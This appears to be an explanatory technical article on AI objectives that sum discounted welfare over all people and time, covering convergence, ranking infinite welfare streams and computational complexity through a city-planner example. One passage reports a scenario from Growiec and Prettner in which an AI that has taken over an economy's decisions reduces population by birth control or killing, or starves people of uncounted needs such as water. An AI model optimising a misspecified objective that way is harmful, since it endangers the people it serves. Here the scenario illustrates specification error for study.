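# AI Objectives That Sum Welfare over Unlimited Time and People: Computing Cost, Approximation Bias and Error Bounds

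## The objective and the example used throughout

A welfare objective for an AI system consists of a formula that scores possible futures by how well people fare in them and an instruction to maximize that score. The most ambitious versions sum welfare over every individual and all future time, giving slightly less weight to later periods. Economists use sums of this kind to judge savings and climate policies, and some AI researchers have proposed these or similar ones as goals for AI systems. A computer can almost never calculate such a sum exactly, so a system with this goal would act on an approximation, and errors in the approximation would affect what it did.

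The formula that the designers write down is the *stated objective*. For a system that behaves according to some rule π, it is

J(π) = E [ Σ_t γ^t Σ_i w_i u_i(s_t) ]

In the formula, s_t is the state of the world in period t, where t runs 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. A state includes everything that affects what happens next. The utility u_i(s_t) measures how well individual i fares in that state, and the weight w_i sets how much that individual counts. Summing these weighted utilities over all individuals gives the welfare of one period. Each period of delay multiplies the weight of welfare by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. The same behaviour can lead to many different futures, so the expectation E averages over them, weighting each by its probability.

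The inner sum is a social welfare function, a rule that turns the utilities of many people into one number. Equal weights give the utilitarian version, which *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes as widely used. Setting every w_i to 1 gives total utility, and setting every w_i to 1 divided by the number of people gives average utility, which *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) treats as the most basic form. Some social welfare functions do not fit the formula. The Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the utility of the worst-off person, which no fixed set of weights can reproduce.

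### A planner and a million residents

Suppose an AI planner for a city of 1,000,000 residents chooses one of 3 actions each year: putting the city's spare money into clinics, buses or savings. Each resident's utility lies between 0 and 1, a year's welfare is the average utility, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A year in which every resident has utility 1 adds 1 to the total if it is the present year, 0.99 if it is next year, and about 0.5 if it is 69 years away. If every resident had utility 1 forever, the total would be 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so every possible total lies between 0 and 100.

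The planner accepts an error of 1 on that scale, or 1% of the range, which is large enough to allow for serious harm. If 10,000 residents fell permanently from the best possible life to the worst, average utility would drop by 0.01 and the objective would fall by exactly 1.

### Policies, values and simulators

The standard mathematical model for a problem like the planner's is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy*, written π in the formula, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation.

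The discounting determines how much of the past a policy has to track. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies one AI agent that maximises the sum of several people's expected discounted payoffs, where their discount factors may differ. In its example, Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. An expansion costs each of them $1 million once and raises their yearly earnings to $6 million each from then on. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Expanding immediately yields a summed payoff of $13 million, and never expanding yields $13.5 million. The best plan is to wait two years and then expand, which yields about $14.1 million. A policy based only on the present state cannot express this plan, because the hotel's state is the same in each of the waiting years.

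The difficulty disappears when everyone shares a single discount factor γ. Bahmani and colleagues note that people with equal discount factors can be treated as one person by adding their rewards, and that the weights can be included in those rewards. The planner then has an ordinary problem with a single reward per year, r(s) = Σ_i w_i u_i(s), and at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. Computing r(s) still requires summing over the million residents.

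The *value function* of a policy, V(s), is the expected discounted sum from state s onward. It obeys a recursion that nearly every method of computing or approximating it exploits:

V(s) = r(s) + γ E [ V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. A policy that holds average utility at 0.6 for ever has a value of 60, and the recursion confirms it: 0.6 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.

The planner cannot try out a century of budgets on the real city, so it needs a *simulator*, a program that takes a state and an action and draws a possible next state. A *rollout* is one simulated future, made by chaining such draws under a given policy. An *estimate* is the computable number that the planner uses in place of the stated objective, such as the average score of many rollouts.

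Estimates can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a policy's true value is 62, and two methods each estimate it four times. The first method returns 58, 66, 61 and 63, and the second returns 64.9, 65.0, 65.1 and 65.0. *Bias* is the average error over repeated tries, which is zero for the first method and 3 for the second. *Variance* is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their own average, which is 8.5 for the first method and 0.005 for the second. The mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, so it is similar for the two methods, at 8.5 and about 9. With more computing, the planner can average 100 independent runs of the first method, which reduces the variance to 0.085 and the typical error to about 0.3, well inside the planner's tolerance. Averaging more runs of the second method still gives an estimate about 3 too high, and the close agreement between runs doesn't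 reveal this error.

### Two kinds of error

Bias and variance both describe the *estimation error*, the difference between the estimate and the stated objective. *Specification error* is the difference between the stated objective and what people want, and better computing does not reduce it. Suppose one policy keeps every resident's welfare at 0.60, and another keeps 990,000 residents at 0.62 and leaves 10,000 at 0. Under the stated objective, the first is worth 60 and the second 61.38, so a planner with no estimation error picks the second. If the residents would not accept that choice, the specification error comes from averaging welfare across residents.

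Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, illustrate how large specification error can get. They model an AI that has taken over an economy's high-level decisions and maximises discounted human welfare. They note that nobody knows the true form of the utility function, or whether it should depend on total consumption or some other combination of individuals' consumption. In their account, maximising total welfare leads to a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. Maximising the average gives the AI a reason to keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing. Maximising the minimum leads it to redistribute until everyone consumes the same amount. In the planner's city, total and average welfare rank every choice the same way only because the population is fixed.

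The outcome can be worse if the AI counts only part of what people consume. In another of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, such an AI cuts the uncounted part to the minimum, and people die if that part is fresh water or oxygen. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The law also applies to estimation error, because estimates are measures.

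### Proposals with this shape

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes an early version, in which an agent maximises an average of the utility values that individual humans assign. Hibbard also considered maximising the minimum instead, but doubted that an agent that helped only the least contented people was politically realistic. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) defines alignment in terms of expected discounted social welfare.

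The most worked-out recent proposal comes from Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham. It replaces welfare with power, in the sense of a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The AI system then does not need to know what anyone actually wants, although it does need a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wrote the objective as an expected discounted sum of aggregate human power. A separate paper of August 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives a closely related formula from axioms. It builds up in stages:

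1. **Goals.** For each person and each possible goal, the system computes the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. It raises each of these numbers to a power above 1 (the authors favour 2), adds them up over all goals, and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result is the person's power in bits. Someone who can secure any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. The exponent rewards reliability: a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 2 goals, a choice between two coin tosses only as 4 × (1/2)² = 1.
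2. **People.** Each person with power I contributes 2^(−ξI), where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. This number shrinks as power grows, so it works as a measure of disempowerment. Present aggregate power P is minus the logarithm of the sum over people.
3. **Time.** The system adds up 2^(−ηP) over all periods, discounted by γ. The parameter η sets the aversion to unevenness over time.
4. **Uncertainty.** It raises that sum to a power ρ, takes the expectation over possible futures, and again takes minus the logarithm.

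How much this differs from the stated objective depends on two parameters, η and ρ. If both are 1, the logarithms and exponents of the last stages cancel, and a system that maximises the result also maximises E [ Σ_t γ^t Σ_i −2^(−ξI_i(s_t)) ]. This is the plain double sum, with every weight equal to 1 and −2^(−ξI) as the utility. With ξ = 1, a person who can secure any one of k goals has a utility of −1/k, which is −1 for one goal, −1/2 for two, and approaches 0 as k grows.

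So the formula protects a person's last real choice. Taking it away lowers that person's term by 1/2, while the term of anyone else who already has two options can rise by less than 1/2, however much power the system gives them. Heitzig and Potham prove the general version in the 2026 paper. They show that when everyone involved starts from 1 bit, gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people cannot make up for one person losing their last bit.

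With other values of η, a period's welfare is no longer a simple sum over people, and any estimate built from a sample of people has to account for this. Consider two futures for two people over two periods, without discounting. In future A, one person has 1 bit and the other has 2 bits in the first period, and they swap in the second. In future B, both have 1 bit in the first period and 2 bits in the second. The plain sum gives both futures a total disempowerment of 1.5. At η = 1.1, the value in the 2025 experiment, the totals are about 1.457 for A and 1.467 for B. The difference is small, but it makes the system prefer A, where disempowerment is spread evenly over the two periods. The 2026 objective satisfies a recursion like the one for V(s) only when the parameter ρ is 1.

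When the stages are not plain sums, their order also matters. Heitzig and Potham combine welfare across people first and then over time, as growth and climate economists tend to do. Welfare philosophers more often add up each life first and then combine the lives.

The experimental evidence so far is thin. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small gridworld, with γ = 0.99, where a locked door blocked the only human. In all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing the human's goal. This is encouraging for the measure of individual power, but it is little evidence about the sum over people, since there was only one person, or about approximation at scale, since the robot could keep its value estimates in a table. The theory in the 2026 paper assumes a finite world in which no state recurs, and estimation in larger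 worlds is left to a follow-up paper.

A broader version of the objective covers every being that can feel pleasure or pain. It subtracts pain from pleasure at each moment, integrates the difference over the being's life, integrates again over all beings that might ever exist, and takes the expectation over possible futures. It does not specify how to measure pleasure or pain, or which beings to include. It also has a loophole that would let a system inflict a burst of agony on someone and then keep them alive in mild contentment until their lifetime total turned positive. A further rule says that no group may gain at the expense of another being's lifetime total. This rule is meant to prevent the sacrifice of a few for the many, but it does not obviously close the loophole, because there the victim and the beneficiary are the same being.

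Mentioning everyone's welfare in a deployed system's guidelines is much weaker than giving the system an objective that sums welfare. The constitution that guides Anthropic's Claude model refers to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings", according to Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align*. That phrase doesn't specify utilities, weights or a discount factor, and a model can take welfare into account without computing a sum over anyone's future.

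For a system that does have to compute such a sum, like the city's planner, the builder first checks that the sum is finite, then estimates how much computation an exact answer would take. An exact answer is usually infeasible, so the builder approximates it with shorter futures, fewer people, learned predictions and old data. The planner then chooses the option with the highest estimate, and choosing this way adds to the error. Finally, the builder looks for a proven bound on the error and, where the bound is too weak to rely on, limits how hard the planner may search.

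## Checking that the sum is finite

When two policies both have infinite value, the stated objective cannot rank them, and no estimate can fix that. Without discounting, a city that keeps average utility at 0.7 forever and one that keeps it at 0.6 would both have an infinite total. A sum can also fail to converge. If welfare alternated between +1 and −1 forever, the running total would keep switching between 1 and 0. The builder can rule out both problems before computing anything by checking how large utility can get, how fast the population can grow and which possible worlds the planner considers.

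### Bounded utility and a fixed population

The city planner passes the simplest check because its yearly welfare never exceeds 1, so its discounted total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), or 100. If utility could also be negative but always stayed between −M and M for some number M, the total would lie between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ). The series then converges absolutely, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The builder can sum over people or years first, and can take the expectation before or after either sum.

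A missing bound on utility can go unnoticed. In Heitzig and Potham's power objective with ξ = 1, a person who has only one possible goal has a utility of −1/p², where p is the probability of attaining it. The utility is −1 if the person is certain to attain the goal, −100 at a 10% chance, and −10,000 at a 1% chance. It has no lower bound unless the list of goals includes one that everyone is sure to attain.

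The sum can stay finite even if utility grows without limit, as long as the discount weights shrink faster than utility grows. If the best attainable utility rose by 0.5% a year, each year's weighted maximum would be 0.99 × 1.005 = 0.99495 times the previous year's, and the total would stay below about 198.

### Growing and infinite populations

The same race between growth and discounting decides the outcome when a planner sums total rather than average utility and the population grows. Suppose N₀ people live in the city now, their number grows by a fraction g each year, and everyone has utility 1. The total is then

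N₀ × Σ_t [γ(1 + g)]^t

which converges only if γ(1 + g) is below 1. At γ = 0.99 and 1% growth, the product is 0.9999, so the multiplier on N₀ is 10,000 instead of 100. At 1.01% growth the multiplier is about a million. At 1.02% the product is 1.000098, every year adds more than the year before, and the sum diverges. Nobody can forecast long-run population growth to a hundredth of a percentage point, so an objective this close to the boundary is of little use even where it is finite.

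Population growth also moves the weight into the far future. The first century carries about 63% of the total weight if the population is constant, but about 1% if it grows by 1% a year. With that growth, half the weight lies more than 6,900 years away, far beyond any truncation horizon that a simulation could reliably reach.

No real city grows forever, and any ceiling on the population makes the sum finite again. The total then depends heavily on the ceiling, so an assumption about crowding many centuries from now would outweigh everything the planner knows about clinics and buses. Starting from a million people and 2% growth, a ceiling of 10 billion gives a maximum total of about 19 billion, and a ceiling of 100 billion gives about 58 billion.

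If the planner's choices affect growth, one policy can have a finite value and another an infinite one. A policy that kept growth at 1.02% for ever, with every resident at a utility of 0.001, would have an infinitely higher value than any policy with 1% growth, however well people lived under the slower growth. The planner would then choose Growiec and Prettner's vast population of barely worthwhile lives.

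A similar problem arises if infinitely many people are alive in a single period. If each person has the same positive weight, the weights sum to infinity, and if each has zero weight, nobody counts. To have a finite sum, the weights have to shrink fast enough along some ordering of the people. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the 21st person counts about a millionth as much as the first. An average over infinitely many people can be finite, but it may depend on the order in which the planner counts them.

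### Uncertainty over every computable world

These checks take the growth rate as given. A more ambitious system would treat the laws of its world as uncertain and average over many candidates. The standard theoretical method uses Ray Solomonoff's prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, chooses actions that maximize expected reward under such a prior.

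Under such a prior, unbounded utility is fatal. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The setting there is a bare one, in which the agent feeds a number into an unknown function and cares about the output. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and perceives in alternation, under these conditions:

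- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and some computable function sets a positive floor under those probabilities.
- Utility depends only on the sequence of the agent's perceptions.
- A program can inspect a finite stretch of perceptions and certify that utility will be at least a certain amount, and there is no ceiling on the amounts it can certify.

The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded below in the same way, it is undefined.

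The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in a fixed list outputs before halting. B is a relative of the Busy Beaver function, and it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each of these n programs that halts, there is a possible world, consistent with everything the agent has seen, whose utility is at least the number the program outputs. The probability of that world is at least some positive computable function of n. So for infinitely many n, the world corresponding to the program that outputs B(n) has a utility of at least 1 divided by its probability, and it contributes at least 1 to the expected total. A series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

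An AI city planner could meet these conditions by accident. Suppose it reads the population from a register, assigns each listed person a utility of at least 0.1, and gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about what the register will show next. The register could show arbitrarily large numbers, so the expected total is infinite under every policy. Discounting by a factor of 0.99 per year does not help, because an enormous number might appear next year, when the discount is only 1%.

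de Blanc lists four ways out, and regards bounded utility as perhaps the simplest, since it guarantees convergence. It has a price for anyone who wants to count people equally. If the planner scored a population of N as N/(N + 10 million), a billion people would score 0.990 and ten billion 0.999, so it would be nearly indifferent between them. Another option is to consider fewer hypotheses, which any practical simulator does anyway. Whoever picks the hypotheses then also picks the largest population the planner can imagine, and that choice can dominate the total, as with the ceilings above.

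The remaining two options are less helpful to a builder. Utility could depend on the world itself rather than on perceptions. The theorem would then not apply, but whether expected utility converges would depend on the particular function. Utility could also be uncomputable. For example, a utility equal to the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's perceptions would be unbounded and still have a finite expectation, but no computer could calculate it.

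### Finite values with no best policy

Even if every policy has a finite value, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI from sums of rewards to utility functions over whole histories of actions and perceptions. They give the example of an agent that can press a button once. Pressing it at step t earns an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it earns nothing. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. The utility never exceeds 1, but no policy is best because pressing one step later always earns more. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, pressing at step 10 or step 11 is equally good and better than pressing at any other step.

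Requiring the utility function to be continuous excludes such cases. A utility function is continuous if, far enough into any history, later events can change the utility by only a tiny amount. The button violates this condition because, after a million steps of waiting, the utility could still turn out to be 0 or almost 1. A discounted sum of bounded utilities satisfies it, as does any other such sum in which the weights on successive periods have a finite total, such as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

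Wyeth and Hutter show that continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists when the agent has finitely many actions and perceptions. In that setting, any sequence of better and better policies has a subsequence that converges to a limiting policy, and continuity prevents the value from dropping at the limit. Continuity here also implies that utility is bounded, so the divergence in de Blanc's theorems cannot arise.

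### Dropping the discount

The sums so far have been finite largely because of discounting, but people have long objected to it on ethical grounds. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and arose from "the weakness of the imagination". Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, take a similar view and point out that at a discount rate of 2% a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts half as much as an identical life that starts today, only because it starts later. At the city planner's γ of 0.99, one resident today outweighs 150 residents 500 years from now.

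Removing the discount creates ethical problems as well as arithmetic ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow described a generation that can invest part of its income, with each unit invested paying a small return every year forever after. Without discounting, the endless return outweighs any sacrifice, so the recommended saving rate approaches 100%, leaving the first generation with almost nothing.

An undiscounted planner could still compare policies by the differences between their welfare streams. Under the overtaking rule, one of several that Zame (2007) sets out in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, the planner keeps a running total of the first stream minus the second. The first stream ranks higher if this total eventually stays above some positive number. Constant welfare of 0.7 therefore ranks above constant welfare of 0.6. But the rule cannot rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against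 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the total keeps returning to zero. The planner could instead compare long-run averages, but two policies that differ only over the next million years have the same long-run average.

Economists usually want a ranking of welfare streams to meet two demands. Equal treatment requires that swapping the welfare of any two generations leaves a stream as good as before. The Pareto principle requires that a stream gets better whenever some generation gains and none loses. Discounting violates equal treatment, and long-run averages violate the Pareto principle. As Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021) recount in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking can meet both demands and be continuous, meaning that sufficiently small changes to every generation's welfare never reverse a strict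 preference. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical score can meet both demands, continuous or not, even if each generation has only two possible welfare levels. The usual kind of stated objective gives each future a number, so it cannot meet both demands.

The proof of the second result starts by listing the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. Each real number r between 0 and 1 then defines a stream in which generation n fares well if qₙ is below r and badly otherwise. Improving one badly-off generation must raise the score, so there is a gap between the scores of the original and improved streams. If s is larger than r, the stream for s has infinitely many extra well-off generations, so it scores higher than even the improved stream for r. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. Each gap would have to contain a different rational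 number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many gaps and only countably many rationals.

A planner might instead rank pairs of streams without scoring them. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking meeting both demands exists, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice, under which certain selections from infinitely many sets exist even without a rule for making them. Zame showed that any such ranking is non-measurable, that its existence does not follow from the weaker axioms that suffice for nearly all of economics, and that nobody can describe it explicitly.

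Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached the same conclusion with a different proof. The proof constructs two streams from each infinite list of dates. In the first stream, generations fare well from the first date to the second, badly from the second to the third, and so on. The second stream swaps the good and bad periods after the first date. The ranking sorts all lists of dates into two classes, according to whether the second stream is strictly better. Lauwers shows that deleting suitable dates from any list moves it into the other class. A classification with this property is called a non-Ramsey set, and proving that one exists also requires the axiom of choice. Any ranking of all infinite streams that a program can carry out will therefore leave some pairs unranked or violate one of the demands.

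*Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) refutes Zame's claim that any ranking with equal treatment leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict preference. It gives a counterexample that meets both demands and strictly ranks almost all pairs. Zame had shown that two sets each have an inner measure of zero, meaning roughly that neither contains a set of positive size, and wrongly inferred the same about their union. Zame's non-constructibility results still hold, so a fair and complete ranking cannot be written down, even if it strictly ranks almost all pairs.

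Weaker demands allow explicit rules. Dubey and colleagues require only that a stream count as better when the share of generations that gain approaches 100% over time. If there are finitely many possible utility levels, a version of the long-run average meets this requirement and treats generations equally. With infinitely many levels, they prove that no score or explicit ranking meets both requirements. The planner could make the number of levels finite by rounding utilities to the nearest hundredth, but welfare over the next million years would still have no effect on the resulting ranking.

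In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) replace equal treatment with a redistribution requirement. If two streams differ for only two generations, and the same generation is worse off in both, the better stream is the one that gives that generation more. They construct an explicit ranking that meets this requirement and the Pareto principle whenever every set of utility levels has a lowest member, as any finite list does. The ranking starts at the lowest level, finds the earliest generation that is at that level in one stream but not in the other, and prefers the stream in which that generation is above it. If there is none, the ranking moves up a level. Because it gives priority to the earliest generation, it prefers 1, 0, 1, 1, … to 0, 1, 1, 1, …, so it does not treat generations equally. With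 more than three utility levels, no numerical score can reproduce it.

A planner, however, only needs to rank the futures its simulator can produce. If these all eventually repeat in cycles, it can compare their long-run average welfare and break ties by the average lead in cumulative welfare. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … then beats 0, 1, 0, 1, … because its lead alternates between 1 and 0 and averages 1/2. This rule can rank any two such streams and meets both original demands. Swapping two generations changes the lead for only a limited time, which leaves its long-run average the same, while improving one generation's welfare raises the lead permanently.

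### Discounting only for extinction

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern reject discounting by date of birth, but they do discount for the chance that later generations will never exist. They imagine an impartial judge who has an equal chance of being any person. With infinitely many possible people, this is impossible, because equal positive chances would add up to infinity. They therefore make the chances equal conditional on the person's generation existing. Each person in generation t then has a weight proportional to σ_t, the probability that humanity survives long enough for that generation to exist.

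Weighting welfare by the probability of survival gives a well-defined objective if individual utility is bounded above and below, non-existence has a utility of zero, and the expected total number of people who will ever live is finite. The last condition is the population test with survival probabilities in place of γ^t. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, the formula is identical to ordinary discounting. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% yearly chance of extinction, which is very pessimistic. If the yearly chance is one in a million, γ is 0.999999, the multiplier for a constant population rises to a million, and permanent population growth of about 0.0001% a year makes the total diverge.

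The condition can fail even if eventual extinction is certain. Suppose the chance of surviving t years is 1,000/(1,000 + t). The yearly risk starts at about 0.1% and halves over the first thousand years, as it might if humanity gradually became safer. Extinction is certain eventually, but the survival probabilities fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, and so is the expected number of people. A 1% probability that humanity never dies out has the same effect, because every generation then has a weight of at least 0.01.

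Chichilnisky and colleagues also discuss a mixed criterion for the case where humanity might last forever, which adds a second term that depends only on the long-run level of utility. This term answers Chichilnisky's 1996 objection that, under a discounted sum, no change confined to sufficiently distant generations can reverse a strict preference. But the term is not continuous in Wyeth and Hutter's sense, because no finite stretch of history determines the long-run level of utility. A planner that used the mixed criterion could again find that waiting is always better.

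Chichilnisky and colleagues also assume that extinction risk comes from outside events that human action barely affects, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and changes in the sun. This assumption is especially doubtful for a powerful AI system, whose choices might affect the risk considerably. An example from Wyeth and Hutter can illustrate the resulting error. An agent earns 1 per step from a safe action or 2 per step from one that carries a 50% chance of ending everything, and the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. If the agent instead built the 50% risk into a fixed discount that applied to both actions, it would value them at 1/3 and 2/3 and choose the dangerous one.

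Putting extinction risk in the simulator solves this by letting the risk depend on the agent's choices. But if survival odds were the only discount, any policy with a tiny chance of removing the risk for good, while keeping people's welfare positive, would have infinite value. Adding a small pure discount keeps the city planner's values finite, but it introduces some of the unequal treatment that Ramsey objected to.

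## Estimating the cost of an exact answer

A finite objective can still take too much computation to calculate. The word "intractable", often used for such objectives, covers several tasks of very different difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes policy evaluation, finding the expected discounted total of one fixed policy, from policy optimisation, finding the policy with the highest total. Both tasks become harder when the planner sees only part of the state, as a real city government does when it learns about residents' health from surveys and hospital records.

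### Endless time in a small model

The infinite sum over time is not the obstacle. Suppose the city has only two possible states, a good year with an average utility of 0.8 and a bad year with 0.4. Under a certain policy, the chance that next year is good is 90% after a good year and 30% after a bad one. The recursion for the value function then gives one equation for each state:

V(good) = 0.8 + 0.99 × [0.9 V(good) + 0.1 V(bad)]

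V(bad) = 0.4 + 0.99 × [0.3 V(good) + 0.7 V(bad)]

The solution is about 70.2 for a good year and 69.3 for a bad one. Each number covers all future years, and the planner finds both without simulating any. A model with n states gives n equations, and solving them by Gaussian elimination takes roughly n³ steps. For 1,000 states that is about a billion steps, or around a second on a laptop.

Finding the best policy is also manageable at this size. A city with 1,000 states and 3 actions has 3^1000 policies, or about 10^477, but the planner doesn't have to compare them one by one. The best action in a state doesn't depend on how the city got there, so the planner can improve the action for each state separately and repeat until no change helps. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, also works. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*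 notes that linear programming solves many models of this type in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

### Many people, many states

Exact computation becomes difficult when the state has to describe many people at once. If each of a city's 100 residents is either well or ill, the city has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. Storing one 8-byte number for each state would fill a billion billion ten-terabyte drives. For a million residents, the number of states has about 301,000 digits. Rawat describes this growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, as a limit on exact dynamic programming, which solves the recursion state by state.

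Summing over people also adds little computation, since adding up a million utilities takes only about a million steps. An exact answer takes so much computation because residents' futures depend on one another. If nobody's health affected anyone else's, and the city spent its money the same way every year, the planner could calculate each resident's expected utility separately and average the results. That would mean solving a million two-state problems instead of one enormous problem. This method fails when illness is infectious or when the policy reacts to how many residents are ill, because each person's prospects then depend on other residents' health.

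Another shortcut works even when residents can infect each other. If the residents are interchangeable, the planner only needs to know how many of the million are ill, which leaves 1,000,001 states. But if age, income or neighbourhood matters, the planner has to track the number ill in each group, and the number of states grows quickly again. Ten groups of 100,000 residents give about 10^50 states.

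### Results from complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. It usually deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether any policy is worth at least 60. These classes matter for planning:

| Class | What a computer needs to solve its problems |
|---|---|
| P | A number of steps polynomial in the length of the description |
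| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution, though perhaps much longer to find one |
| PP | Polynomial time with random choices, for an answer that is right more than half the time, perhaps by a tiny margin |
| NP^PP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution, given free answers to problems in PP |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, however long the computation takes |
| EXP | Exponential time |
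| NEXP | Exponential time to check a proposed solution |

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it, or even proved that P is smaller than PSPACE. P is provably smaller than EXP.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that finding the best policy is P-complete for a planner that sees the whole state, whether the horizon is finite, infinite with discounting, or infinite with long-run averages. An exact answer can therefore be computed in polynomial time, but even vast numbers of parallel processors probably cannot speed this up much unless the world is deterministic.

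These results assume that the description lists every state. For the 100 residents, the list has 10^30 entries, so "polynomial" means polynomial in 10^30. Any practical description is far shorter, because it names 100 variables and gives rules for how each one changes. The problem is much harder when running time is measured against the length of that short description. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) found in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that with a sufficiently succinct description, no algorithm can compute the best policy in polynomial time, a result that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. For long-run average rewards, short descriptions raise the complexity to EXP or NEXP, depending on the variant.

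Partial observation makes an exact answer hard to compute even if there are few states, because the best action can depend on everything the planner has ever observed. If a yearly survey has 10 possible results, there are 10^20 possible records after 20 years, and a full policy needs an action for each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon. The planner could consider only policies short enough to write down, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that evaluating one such policy is PP-complete and finding the best one is NP^PP-complete.

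With an infinite horizon, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves this for planners that have only probabilistic information about the state and face an infinite or indefinite horizon. The result also covers discounted totals, but it matters less there. Discounting makes the distant future negligible, so an algorithm can compute the best value to within any positive tolerance by solving a long finite problem. It cannot always determine whether the best value exceeds a given threshold, because the two might be exactly equal, but a planner that accepts an error of 1 does not need to know this.

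An exact answer is even harder to compute when planning is split between systems. Suppose one AI system runs the clinics and another runs the buses, each has access only to its own data, and both pursue the same objective. Finding their best joint policy is NEXP-complete if the horizon is shorter than the number of states, so no polynomial-time method exists.

AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable world, is even harder to compute. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that no algorithm can approximate its choices, even by running forever and revising its answer until it settles. They also showed that such an algorithm does exist for a version of AIXI that accepts slightly suboptimal choices, although nobody could tell when its answer had settled.

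### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Some philosophers and computer scientists have used such results to judge machines that choose actions by their consequences. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) compared the time needed to check an action against hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties. Hedonism took the least time, and the other two were in the same complexity class. Miles Brundage discussed the computational limits of ethical machines less formally in 2014.

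The formal results depend heavily on how a researcher turns an ethical theory into a computational problem. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius point out that Reynolds found exponential worst-case time for both consequentialism and deontology, while Lindner and colleagues later found that checking a plan takes linear time under two forms of deontology and is PSPACE-complete under utilitarianism. Such a gap can arise, for example, because checking a plan against a list of forbidden acts takes a single pass, while checking that no other plan would be better requires searching the alternatives.

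Stenseke and Balkenius also ran a small experiment with ten simulated situations, in which each action had a fixed outcome value between −40 and 40. One algorithm compared the outcomes of all available actions every time. Another did this only until it found the best action for a situation, then stored that action as a rule. Both reached the best outcomes, and the version with stored rules used a twentieth of the computing. The saving depends on the same situations coming up again. In a city with 10^30 states, almost no state would recur, so each rule would have to cover many different states and might not pick the best action in all of them.

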